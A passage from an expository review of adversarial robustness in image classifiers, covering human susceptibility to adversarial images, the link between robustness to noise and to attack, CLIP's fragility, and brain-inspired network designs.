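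Random noise of a similar size is nearly harmless. In the Tübingen experiment, noise at w = 0.1 lowered people's accuracy by about five percentage points, and on a picture of this size that noise has a magnitude of about 22 (√150,528 × 0.1/√3). Human vision therefore shares a weakness with machine vision, because it tolerates a change in a random direction far better than a similar-sized change in a well-chosen one.

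But 30 is also about five times the usual ImageNet budget, and a change that large may alter the correct answer. Squared distances add up across pixels, so an attacker with a budget of 30 could replace about (30/130)², or 5%, of a photograph with part of an unrelated one. That is a square about 52 pixels on each side, big enough for a recognisable cat's face. If a picture of a dog has a cat's face in it, a person who answers "cat" has not clearly made a mistake. Guo and colleagues make the same complaint about earlier work, noting that above a distance of about 20 an attacker can fool people by pasting in an object. Gaziv and colleagues did show that people's answers can change a great deal while a picture stays fairly close to the original, but it is harder to say whether those answers were wrong.

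The same doubt arises at smaller perturbation budgets. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examines the kind of multi-resolution classifier that Fort favours. Some alterations within 8/255 fooled the classifier, and these "not infrequently" changed how the picture looked to people too. This observation comes from inspecting attacked images, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but it suggests that some answers counted as errors in robustness benchmarks may not be errors.

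Forced choices add another uncertainty, because a participant who sees only a mess still has to name an animal, and that answer may count as a successful attack. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test in which people label images from CIFAR-10 or a set of handwritten digits by choosing one of ten classes or a "Cannot tell" button, which helps separate recognition from lucky guesses. But confusion alone can't explain Gaziv's result, because people who saw only a mess would have had no reason to agree on the target category.

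### Visual illusions

Some people defend machine vision by pointing out that optical illusions fool humans, even though evolution has had a long time to improve human sight. They regard illusions as adversarial examples for humans, and argue that nobody should expect a machine to have no adversarial examples.

Whether visual illusions count as adversarial examples depends partly on the definition. Under Borji's widest definition, any image that a system gets wrong is adversarial, so the checkerboard illusion, in which equal greys look different, qualifies. The two narrower definitions start from an unaltered original. Most illusions don't fit them, because an artist designs the whole picture and the mistake is usually about brightness, size or motion, not what the object is. Elsayed and colleagues also note that illusions generally don't resemble small alterations of natural images.

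Borji accepts that people have blind spots but gives four reasons why this doesn't excuse machines:

1. Human vision is imperfect, but it is much more robust than machine vision, especially at recognising objects.
2. Illusions take skill and effort to create, while an attacker can often fool a network with a single step along its gradient.
3. Illusions are the small price of a good bargain. Evolution gave up a little accuracy on a tiny share of images in return for great robustness elsewhere, whereas adversarial examples are common and can cause costly mistakes.
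4. The brain has many interconnected regions, and different illusions exploit different functions, such as motion processing, attention and grouping. Machines do less, and more adversarial examples may turn up as they become more complicated.

The first reply is correct for the natural changes in the Tübingen experiments and for the small alterations that Veerabadran and colleagues used. The second is less convincing than it used to be. Illusions were hard to make because nobody had a gradient to follow, but an adversarially trained network now provides a usable substitute. Once Gaziv and colleagues had trained theirs, they could produce 100 altered pictures in under five minutes on one graphics processor, without an artist.

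Their results also count against the third reply. They could start from holiday snaps, social media pictures or even pure noise and still move people towards a chosen category more than half the time, so more than a tiny share of images are vulnerable at a distance of 30. Borji's description still seems fair at the distances used in ordinary benchmarks. The fourth reply may weaken Borji's case more than it helps. If richer vision brings more kinds of illusion, a machine that saw as people do would acquire new weaknesses along with new abilities.

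### Attacking a brain nobody can compute

All of these experiments share a limit that adding participants would not remove. The strongest attacks on a network use its weights, and nobody has the equivalent for a brain. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, call the function that human vision computes "computationally intractable". Researchers therefore cannot construct an optimal attack on a person, so they have to use attacks developed on models and hope that they transfer.

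Square Attack doesn't need access to a model's weights, but it isn't practical on people either. It makes 5,000 attempts on one picture, which would take a participant about three hours at the 2.2 seconds per trial of the Tübingen experiments. In that time, the participant would become tired and learn exactly what the picture showed.

A borrowed attack can show that people are vulnerable, but its failure doesn't show that they are robust. The estimate that people get about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images right has this weakness. Attacks from ordinary networks suggested that people were almost immune, but later attacks from adversarially trained networks changed most of their answers. In the monkey experiment, the effect of the smallest alterations grew 2.7 times between the second day and the sixth, only because the model of the neurons improved. Gaziv and colleagues describe their figures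 as lower bounds because their networks still differ from people, and a closer match might produce stronger attacks.

Adversarially trained networks are probably better stand-ins for human vision because they seem to discard some of the same detail that people lose at the edge of their vision. Harrington and Deza built images that produced nearly the same internal response in a network as a given photograph did, and showed them to 12 people for 100 milliseconds at a time. When the images were built using an ordinary network, people could tell them from the photographs almost perfectly. When the network was adversarially trained, people did worse the further the images were from the centre of their gaze, until they were close to guessing. This doesn't make such a network a good model of everything else people see.

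The first premise holds as a matter of degree. People recognise objects through a wide range of natural changes, including unfamiliar ones. Small alterations to ordinary photographs that defeat undefended networks barely change people's choices, at least when the alterations are generated using a model. Larger alterations can affect people's choices, and nobody knows how small an alteration a perfect attack on human vision would need.

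Human vision may appear robust partly because nobody can compute the gradient for a person's brain. A software copy would lose that protection. An attacker who obtained its weights could compute the gradient and might find weaknesses that people have always had.

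## Whether coping with natural change also protects against adversarial change

A vision system that could generalise to any kind of change would by definition withstand both fog and noise computed to fool it. Nobody has built one, so the practical question is whether a network that gets better at coping with fog, odd angles and drawings also becomes harder to attack. If it does, "solving generalisation" is one problem, and work on either natural or adversarial change helps with both. Otherwise, a system could become excellent in bad weather and remain as easy to fool as before.

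Engineers already tend to treat robustness to natural change and robustness to attack separately. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which is about hardening models against attack, distinguishes this in a footnote from "robust finetuning", which prepares models for unfamiliar data. But the two kinds of robustness are mathematically linked, at least for random noise.

### Random noise and the nearest mistake

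Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples are about as close to ordinary pictures as we should expect, given how often networks fail in random noise.

Suppose a network classifies a picture correctly, and the nearest decision boundary is flat and lies at a Euclidean distance d. Now shift each of the picture's values by an independent random amount from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ. Whether the noisy copy crosses the boundary depends only on how far the noise moves it in the one direction that points straight at the boundary. That movement also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. The error rate is therefore

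Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t.

At an error rate of 1%, the nearest mistake is 2.33σ from the original picture, because Φ(−2.33) is about 0.01. The noise shifts all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, and the squares of those shifts add up to about 3,072σ², so the noise has a typical length of √3072 × σ, or about 55σ. The nearest mistake is therefore about 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy, which the network classifies correctly 99% of the time.

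With σ = 0.1, the two distances are 0.23 and 5.54. The RobustBench leaderboard allows a Euclidean change of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, so an attacker would need less than half the allowed change to fool a network that copes with nearly all noise of this strength.

If a network's decision boundary is flat, its robustness to noise and to adversarial change are linked. A low error rate in noise then means that the nearest mistake is some distance from the input, and moving that mistake further away also lowers the error rate in noise.

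But ordinary gains in accuracy move the boundary very little. Cutting the error rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, moves the nearest mistake only from 2.33σ to 3.09σ. At one error in a billion, it is only 6σ away. To withstand perturbations up to the leaderboard's budget of 0.5, the network in the example would have to make fewer than about three errors in ten million noisy copies. To push the nearest mistake out as far as the noise itself, it would need an error rate of about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹.

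Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on trained networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then ran an attack to look for the nearest mistake. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most distances were close to the prediction. For example, one network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. The formula puts the nearest "poodle" at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong answer found a mistake at only 0.024, so the formula gives a rough distance but doesn't guarantee that no mistake is nearer.

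They also use a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, and μ is less than half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a mistake. A flat boundary keeps mistakes as far away as the theorem allows. The theorem applies to the noisy copies but not to the clean picture they came from, so a network can learn to resist small alterations to the clean picture without getting any better in noise, as one adversarially trained network for handwritten digits did.

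Training experiments mostly confirmed the link between the two kinds of robustness. Training on noisy images made networks moderately harder to attack, and adversarial training improved their performance on noisy images and, even more, on blurred ones. Several published defences that later turned out not to work had also failed to improve performance on noisy images, so testing on noise is an easy way to spot a defence that doesn't work.

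Adversarial training, however, reduced accuracy in fog and low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was right 85.7% of the time and an adversarially trained one only 55.3%. A likely reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint differences, and fog makes every difference faint. Random noise resembles an attack more than other natural changes do, so a link between natural and adversarial robustness was most likely to appear there.

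### Useful features that people can't see

The formula gives the distance to a mistake, but it doesn't explain why networks depend on patterns that an attacker can change so cheaply. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that the patterns are useful. They call any number that a program can compute from an image a feature. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature u is useful if E[y·u(x)] is above zero, meaning that it tends to agree with the correct label. It is robust if

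E[min over δ in Δ of y·u(x + δ)]

is also above zero, meaning that it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted alteration δ. A feature can be useful without being robust, and ordinary training rewards a network for using it anyway.

Their main experiment on CIFAR-10 tests whether such features exist:

1. Train an ordinary network on the training pictures.
2. For each picture, choose a new class at random. A picture of a dog might get "ship".
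3. Compute a small alteration that makes the network answer "ship". To a person, the picture still shows a dog.
4. Label the altered picture "ship" and put it in a new training set. Nearly all the labels in this set look wrong to people.
5. Train a second network from scratch on the new set only.
6. Test it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The second network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. It had seen hardly any useful examples of what a ship looks like to a person. It learned about ships from the faint alterations, and that knowledge worked on real photographs of them.

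A harder version replaced the random labels with a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, got the same wrong label. The visible shapes then consistently matched the wrong label, so a network that relied on them would fail on ordinary pictures. The network trained this way still scored 43.7% on them. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

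Ilyas and colleagues also ran roughly the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training pictures to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way, without attacks, became fairly robust. So the weakness comes partly from the data, and changing the data can reduce it without changing the training method. If different networks learn the same features, that would also explain why an alteration computed for one network often fools another. Network designs that learned more from the mislabelled pictures were also easier to fool with alterations computed for another network.

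In one reply, Gabriel Goh found that a little information about visible shapes leaks into the randomly relabelled set, which accounts for a small part of the 63.3%. This leak can't explain the result with the fixed rule, where it would lower accuracy. In another reply, Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a second network learns nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are just bugs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that useful fragile features are one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that even the sceptics who set out to test the result replicated and extended it, and raises the question of whether the features are real properties of the world or artefacts.

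The experiment doesn't show whether coping with natural change also protects against adversarial change, because its test pictures came from the same source as its training pictures. The invisible features help networks classify new pictures from that source, which is the weakest sense of generalisation, but the experiment didn't test whether they still help with a new camera or in a snowstorm. The result does cast some doubt on the idea that better generalisation will automatically remove adversarial examples, since the features that raise ordinary test scores are also part of what makes these networks vulnerable.

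### Comparisons across many models

If the same ability made networks robust to both natural and adversarial change, networks that resist attack should also do well on unfamiliar photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern in 204 ImageNet models.

They first had to separate robustness from accuracy, since a more accurate model usually does better on every test. They fitted a curve, β, that predicts a model's accuracy on a new set of photographs from its accuracy on the standard one, using ordinary models only. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

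acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the new one.

On ImageNetV2, a new set of test photographs collected by closely following ImageNet's original method, effective robustness had a correlation of −0.05 with robustness to attack and 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur. A model's resistance to attack was therefore almost useless for predicting how it would cope with new photographs. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural changes, and it did not help reliably. The best model trained this way reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while another gained nothing from 300 times the usual amount of data.

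There were exceptions. Adversarially trained models beat the prediction by 6.7 and 4.9 points on two tests that use short runs of nearly identical video frames and score a model on the frame it handles worst. This makes sense, because picking the worst frame is a mild form of attack. But these models had lost so much accuracy overall that ordinary ones usually did as well or better. The gain was more useful on ImageNet-R, a collection of renditions such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures, where one adversarially trained model beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points.

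Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the more pessimistic reading. They found that progress on artificial tests can carry over to some real changes, especially in texture and image style. It didn't carry over to others, such as a change of geography, and no method they tried helped consistently, so the findings of the two studies conflict less than their abstracts suggest.

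Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found that accuracy on familiar data often predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data almost perfectly. After a standard rescaling of both scores, a straight line based on ImageNet accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy. For clean and foggy CIFAR-10 pictures, the figure was 99.0%. This suggests that improving accuracy can also improve robustness to natural change, but the pattern doesn't always hold. Models that were 95% accurate at detecting tumours in tissue slides from familiar hospitals ranged from 50% to 95% at a new one, and *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases where models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data.

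General accuracy poorly predicts accuracy under Gaussian noise, the change most closely tied to attacks. A straight line explained only 44% of the variation, one of the worst fits.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why an attack would break the pattern altogether. They represent two classes as clouds of points and a natural change as a push in a random direction unrelated to the model. In a space of n dimensions, a push of length β moves the points only about β/√n along the one direction a linear classifier uses. The push therefore has little effect on any particular model, and all models stay close to the same line. An attacker who knows the model can aim the entire push along that direction, which makes it √n times as effective. For a CIFAR-10 picture, √n is about 55, which is also the ratio of the length of typical noise to σ.

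An attacker can choose changes that exploit a particular model's weaknesses, while natural changes such as weather occur regardless of the model. A model can therefore improve steadily against natural change while remaining almost defenceless against attack.

### Defences that make natural change harder

Some later studies found that the two kinds of robustness conflict. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain how adversarial training can make a network rely more on shortcuts. If a network recognises a waterbird only by the bird itself, an attacker can concentrate all the allowed change to the image there. The attacker has to spread that change over a larger area if the network also uses the water behind the bird. Adversarial training can therefore push the network to use the background, even though this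 will mislead it when a waterbird stands in a forest.

In a simple linear model, adversarial training provably increases reliance on misleading features when the total Euclidean change to the input is limited. When the change to each input value is limited separately, this happens only if the misleading features are larger in scale than the real ones. Twenty adversarially trained networks behaved much as the theory predicts, relying on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did across five sets of images.

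Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared 55 models in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. Adversarial training cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.9% to 9.1% on ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. Accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures also fell, from 75.9% to 66.1%, so part of the loss was not specific to ObjectNet. But accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R rose from 35.4% to 40.3%.

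The size of the conflict depends on the network. For ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer (a newer design than ResNet-50), adversarial training lowered the ObjectNet score only slightly, from 13.2% to 12.7%, and raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 32.8% to 50.7%.

The relationship between the two kinds of robustness also depends on the data and on the kind of attack used in training. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found conditions in which both improve together. This happened when the attack could change each input value only by a limited amount and the misleading feature was moderately correlated with the label. It also happened with a stronger correlation, provided the real feature was easy to learn. Their data are artificial, and they say the trade-off persists in many cases.

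Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image by training on alterations with a simple, shared structure, instead of computing an unrelated pattern for each picture. This is plausible, since fog and lighting also change many pictures in similar ways. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the usual perturbation budget can't describe weather, lighting or a faulty camera, and proposes training against models of natural variation instead.

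Robustness to attack can still persist under a natural change in the images, even where it does not improve accuracy under that change. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained networks to resist attacks on several kinds of image and found that the resistance carried over to a kind not used in training.

### CLIP, strong in one way and weak in the other

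CLIP is the clearest example of a model that copes with natural change but not with adversarial change. OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP learned by matching 400 million web images to their accompanying text. It classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest, so it can be tested on ImageNet without being trained on it.

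This reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven natural variations of it by up to 75%. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, give figures for a version built on ResNet-101. The ordinary ResNet-101 was right on 76.2% of ImageNet photographs and 37.7% of the renditions in ImageNet-R. CLIP scored 62.3% and 68.0%. (The renditions cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes, which makes that test easier.)

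They then attacked both kinds of model, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255. A weak attack that takes a single step along the gradient left the CLIP models with 6% to 15% accuracy and ordinary networks with 8% to 22%. BIM, a stronger attack that takes many small steps, reduced all the CLIP models to 0% and the best ordinary network to about 2%. For half of the pictures, an attacker could fool CLIP by changing each value by about 0.001, which is a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Fooling ordinary networks took changes two to four times as large, even though CLIP was much better with drawings and odd photographs.

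Writing in a picture can also affect how CLIP classifies it, because CLIP learned from text. Ordinary classifiers mostly lack this weakness. Adding the name of a wrong class caused a 34.7% drop in robustness compared with ordinary models.

Another test measured how well CLIP detects pictures that belong to none of its known classes. It normally scored 94.68% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) reports that altering each pixel value by 1/255 pushed the score below 10%. An attacker could therefore make CLIP treat unfamiliar pictures as familiar, defeating the safeguard meant for unfamiliar conditions.

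CLIP's success with natural change may also owe less to general vision than it first seemed. Wang, Jia and colleagues attribute some of it to test pictures that also appear in the training data. OpenAI found that such overlap rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, so it probably explains little of CLIP's success. A better explanation is that CLIP's training made it broadly familiar with the kinds of pictures used in the tests. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that models trained by CLIP's method on ImageNet pictures and captions were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures, so CLIP's advantage came from its web data rather than from learning with language.

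CLIP lost its advantage on images unlike those in its web training data. It correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in a standard test, fewer than a very simple classifier working on raw pixels, and its training data contained almost no similar images. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that even a mild change can cause a disproportionate drop in CLIP's accuracy if that kind of change was rare in training. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), CLIP was also not significantly more robust than other models when researchers measured robustness relative to a different collection of photographs instead of ImageNet.

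### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Training newer models on more web data has not closed the gap. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that most CLIP models are less robust to attack than their training set sizes would predict. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), images altered using public CLIP models also misled commercial AI systems, some of which failed to recognise that an image and its altered copy showed the same person.

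*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) directly tests whether the two kinds of robustness change together. The researchers passed the information in a vision transformer through a bottleneck, which they narrowed in steps. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in line with clean accuracy, while robustness to attack was low throughout. They conclude that vulnerability to attack has a separate cause from a general lack of capacity. The evidence for this is a little weaker than they suggest, because robustness to attack was already too low to fall much further. But the network with the widest bottleneck coped with most corruptions and was still easy to attack.

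Hardening CLIP against attack has often weakened one of its strengths, coping with natural change. The usual method is to briefly continue a finished model's training on attacked ImageNet pictures. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that two popular versions of this method lowered CLIP's accuracy by about 50 and 45 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that an earlier network had misclassified, and by about 30 on ObjectNet. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) also found that hardened CLIP models can be more vulnerable than the original to difficult natural images and misleading text.

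*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examines which parts of a network protect it against attack. The researchers replaced the layers of an ordinary CLIP model, one after another, with layers from a hardened one. Robustness to attack levelled off once they had replaced the first layer, which converts pixels into internal signals, and part of the next. The protection therefore seems to depend mostly on how the network filters pixels, long before it identifies what the picture shows. If so, getting better at recognising things like cows and beaches would not be enough to protect it.

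The conflict may still be avoidable. *Double Visual Defense* attributes the losses to the narrow extra training, which used only ImageNet. Its own model, ΔCLIP, was trained on attacked images from the start, using a broad collection of data. It matched or beat ordinary CLIP models on clean images and kept far more of its accuracy on varied images than the hardened versions did, while also resisting attack. This is the best evidence so far that one model can have a good degree of both kinds of robustness. But ΔCLIP still had to train on attacks, since ordinary CLIP models trained on the same kind of broad data had almost no resistance to them.

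## Whether machines built to see like humans are more robust

Nobody has built a complete copy of human vision, so nobody can test directly whether one would be robust. But researchers have copied parts of it, including the filters at the start of the visual cortex, the responses of monkey neurons and the poor eyesight of newborns. If the second premise is right, some of these partial copies should cope better than ordinary networks with both bad weather and attacks, and more human-like networks should generally be more robust.

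How robust these machines appear depends largely on the size of the attack. Studies of human-like vision often limit attacks to between 0.25/255 and 1/255, well below the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, because larger attacks reduce the accuracy of most undefended networks to almost zero, making it impossible to tell which are more robust. A method can therefore do well in these studies and still be far from robust by the standard of the public leaderboard.

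### Copying the first stage of the visual cortex

The protection in a hardened CLIP model seems to lie mostly in its first layers, which filter pixels. Primates have a comparable early stage, the primary visual cortex (V1), which is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Many V1 neurons respond to stripes or edges of one width and orientation at one place in the field of view.

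In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) measured how well the internal signals of 30 ImageNet networks predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 to 450 images. They then attacked the networks with very small changes to the input images. Networks that predicted the V1 responses better tended to be harder to fool, with a correlation of 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

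They then built the resemblance in. Their design, VOneNet, replaces the first block of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1 that works in three steps:

1. A bank of 512 filters looks for stripes. Each filter has its own orientation, stripe width and size, drawn at random from the distributions that neuroscientists have measured in primates.
2. Half of the filters behave like "simple cells", which respond only when the light and dark bands line up with the filter. The other half behave like "complex cells", which respond to the same stripes wherever the bands fall.
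3. The model adds random noise to every response, with a variance equal to the response itself. Real neurons are similarly unreliable, and fire a different number of times whenever the animal sees the same picture.

The rest of the network is standard and learns in the usual way. With this front end, all three architectures that Dapello and colleagues tried became substantially harder to attack, with a small loss of accuracy on clean images. The advantage was clearest at perturbation limits such as 1/255, where the original networks were almost reduced to guessing. Gains against noise, blur and digital corruptions such as compression were more moderate.

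On average across attacks and corruptions, the V1 version of ResNet-50 beat the original by 18% and the better of two specialised defences by about 3%. Adversarial training helped against attacks but lowered accuracy on corrupted images, while a method designed for corruptions helped with those but gave almost no protection against attacks. Copying part of the biological visual system helped with both, as the second premise predicts.

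Much of the protection against attack came from the noise, although noise alone could not explain it. When Dapello and colleagues switched the noise off only during the attack, a large part of the protection remained, so training with noise had made the later layers rely on more robust signals.

Noise also makes a defence hard to test. An attacker who follows the gradient of a random network gets a slightly different direction each time, so the attack may fail because the gradients are unreliable rather than because the network is robust. Dapello and colleagues tried to prevent this by averaging ten gradients at every step. They also checked that larger perturbations eventually brought accuracy down to 0%, as a working attack should. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) left all seven VOneNets out of a later comparison because AutoAttack could not run on them,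 and it suggests that earlier studies overestimated these models' robustness. The size of the gain is therefore in doubt, although AutoAttack's failure to run doesn't show that the defence is weak.

The evidence on natural change doesn't have this problem. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) kept the V1 filters but drew their settings evenly from the possible range instead of from the measured distributions. Robustness to corruptions fell by a relative 8.72%, so the particular mix of filters found in primates seems to matter, not just the use of stripe detectors. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) also models the processing before signals reach the cortex, and its V1 models had no noise.

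### Training towards recordings from the brain

Engineers can also train a network to respond as neurons do, without changing its design. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) did this with the inferior temporal cortex, the brain's recognition area. According to MIT News, they used existing recordings of neurons in monkeys that were looking at images. They report that this training made the networks behave more like people and made them harder to attack.

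This tests the premise more directly than VOneNet does, because the researchers did not choose a mechanism they already suspected would help. They trained the model to match neural activity, and it became more robust as a result.

Conversely, making networks more robust doesn't seem to make them more brain-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared networks with neurons in macaque inferior temporal cortex and V4, an earlier visual area. Nine adversarially trained networks were no more similar to the neurons than ordinary networks were. Adversarial training had still changed them a good deal, since they no longer resembled the ordinary networks much.

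In V1, by contrast, the adversarially trained networks that Dapello, Marques and colleagues tested predicted responses better than any ordinary network did. Learning to resist attacks may therefore make a network filter images more like the brain does, without making it represent objects as the brain does.

### Shape bias and how researchers measure it

Many attempts at human-like vision try to increase shape bias, which is how often a classifier goes by an object's shape when shape and surface texture suggest different answers. Outlines usually remain recognisable in fog, in blur and when a photograph is replaced by a drawing, so a network that relied on them ought to be robust to these changes. An attacker might also find an outline harder to alter than a faint texture.

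The standard test uses pictures such as the cat with elephant skin. Researchers count how many the network labels by shape and how many by texture, and calculate

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture).

Adults score about 0.96 and four-year-olds about 0.90, while ordinary networks usually score between 0.2 and 0.4.

The formula excludes every picture whose label matches neither its shape nor its texture. Suppose a network labels nine of 100 such test pictures by shape and one by texture, and gives the other 90 labels that match neither. Its shape bias is 0.9, about the same as a young child's, although only ten of its labels matched either the shape or the texture. Burgert and colleagues' objection about textured backgrounds also applies to these pictures.

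Training can also raise a network's shape-bias score without helping it much on other kinds of picture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) tested a ResNet-50 trained on images repainted in random styles, a well-known way to raise shape bias. The test used scenes whose elements form a larger shape, such as a forest arranged to look like a cat. The network found the hidden shape in only 14.3% of them, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and its internal signals still grouped the pictures by scene. It had learned to ignore texture in one kind of picture but little about how parts make up a whole.

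### Starting with poor eyesight

Lu and colleagues suspect that people rely on shape because they start life with poor eyesight. Newborns see a blurred, faded and nearly colourless world, so they can make out large, high-contrast forms but not fine texture. Children who have cataracts removed after birth miss part of this normal development and can have lasting trouble seeing how the parts of a face or object fit together. Neural networks normally train on sharp pictures from the start.

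The researchers collected decades of measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and turned them into a schedule for altering training pictures, which they call a developmental visual diet. In the balanced version, each pass through the training data stands for two months of life. The schedule changes three things:

- **Sharpness.** The blur matches a child's measured acuity at each age. For a picture 224 pixels wide, a newborn's acuity corresponds to a blur with a standard deviation of about nine pixels.
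- **Contrast.** The program breaks each picture into waves of different widths and deletes the weak ones. At birth, in the balanced version, it deletes any wave with less than one ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. This threshold falls as the simulated child grows.
- **Colour.** Each picture is a mixture of its grey and coloured versions, and the share of colour rises with age.

Only the training diet changes, and all the tests use normal, sharp pictures. With 1.5 million training images, the strongest diet raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90. On a smaller training set, shape bias reached 0.94.

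The strong diets reduced accuracy somewhat. On the larger set, an ordinary ResNet-50 was right 63.0% of the time. The balanced diet lowered this by 4.3 percentage points and produced a shape bias of 0.83. The mildest diet raised accuracy slightly, to 65.0%, and still doubled shape bias to 0.70, so a moderate gain in shape bias need not reduce accuracy.

Contrast mattered far more than blur, the focus of most earlier work. A network trained with only the change in contrast reached a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for one trained with only the change in sharpness. The order of the images also mattered, as shape bias was lower when Lu and colleagues presented the same mixture of simulated poor and good eyesight in random order.

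The diet made the network much more robust to natural changes in images. Lu and colleagues tested 16 kinds of degradation, including rain, snow, blur and compression. When the degradation was strong, the balanced network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on poor image quality. Its accuracy on blurred objects and faces fell at roughly the same rate as people's.

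Some of this improvement may come from familiarity, since the network saw blurred pictures early in training. The gains on noise are better evidence of generalisation, because neither network had trained on noise. The contrast schedule is a likely explanation, since noise adds a little power to many waves and the network had learned not to rely on weak ones.

The balanced network also did better under an attack that follows the gradient in many small steps, with 39% accuracy against the ordinary network's 11%. But the attack could change each pixel value by only 0.001, which is about a quarter of a brightness step and roughly a sixteenth of the usual ImageNet budget. The study also counts Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise as "black-box attacks". This noise is random rather than chosen to cause errors, so it tests robustness to noisy cameras more than to attackers.

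Lu and colleagues also compared their method with adversarial training, which took 4.6 times as much computing time. The adversarially trained networks did well against gradient-based attacks, but the balanced network was more robust to random noise and most natural degradations. The adversarially trained networks had a much lower shape bias, so their resistance to attack probably didn't come from relying on shape.

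*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, November 2025) presents a similar idea, with two differences. Its networks learn without labels, which is closer to how an infant learns, and their training also copies the continuity of what an infant sees. An object looks much the same from one moment to the next, so the training makes a network's responses to neighbouring video frames more similar. The pictures also go from grey to coloured and from blurred to sharp during the first 30% of training.

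In one experiment, the networks trained on about 35,000 frames from a camera worn on one child's head. A ResNet trained in this way recognised 63.0% of objects in new frames, compared with 54.9% after standard training. Its average error score on corrupted frames was 77.1, compared with 85.7 after standard training. As in Lu's study, the natural order was best. In a separate experiment on colour alone, the error score was 84.8 when colour increased over time, 87.3 when the stages came in random order and 94.1 when colour decreased.

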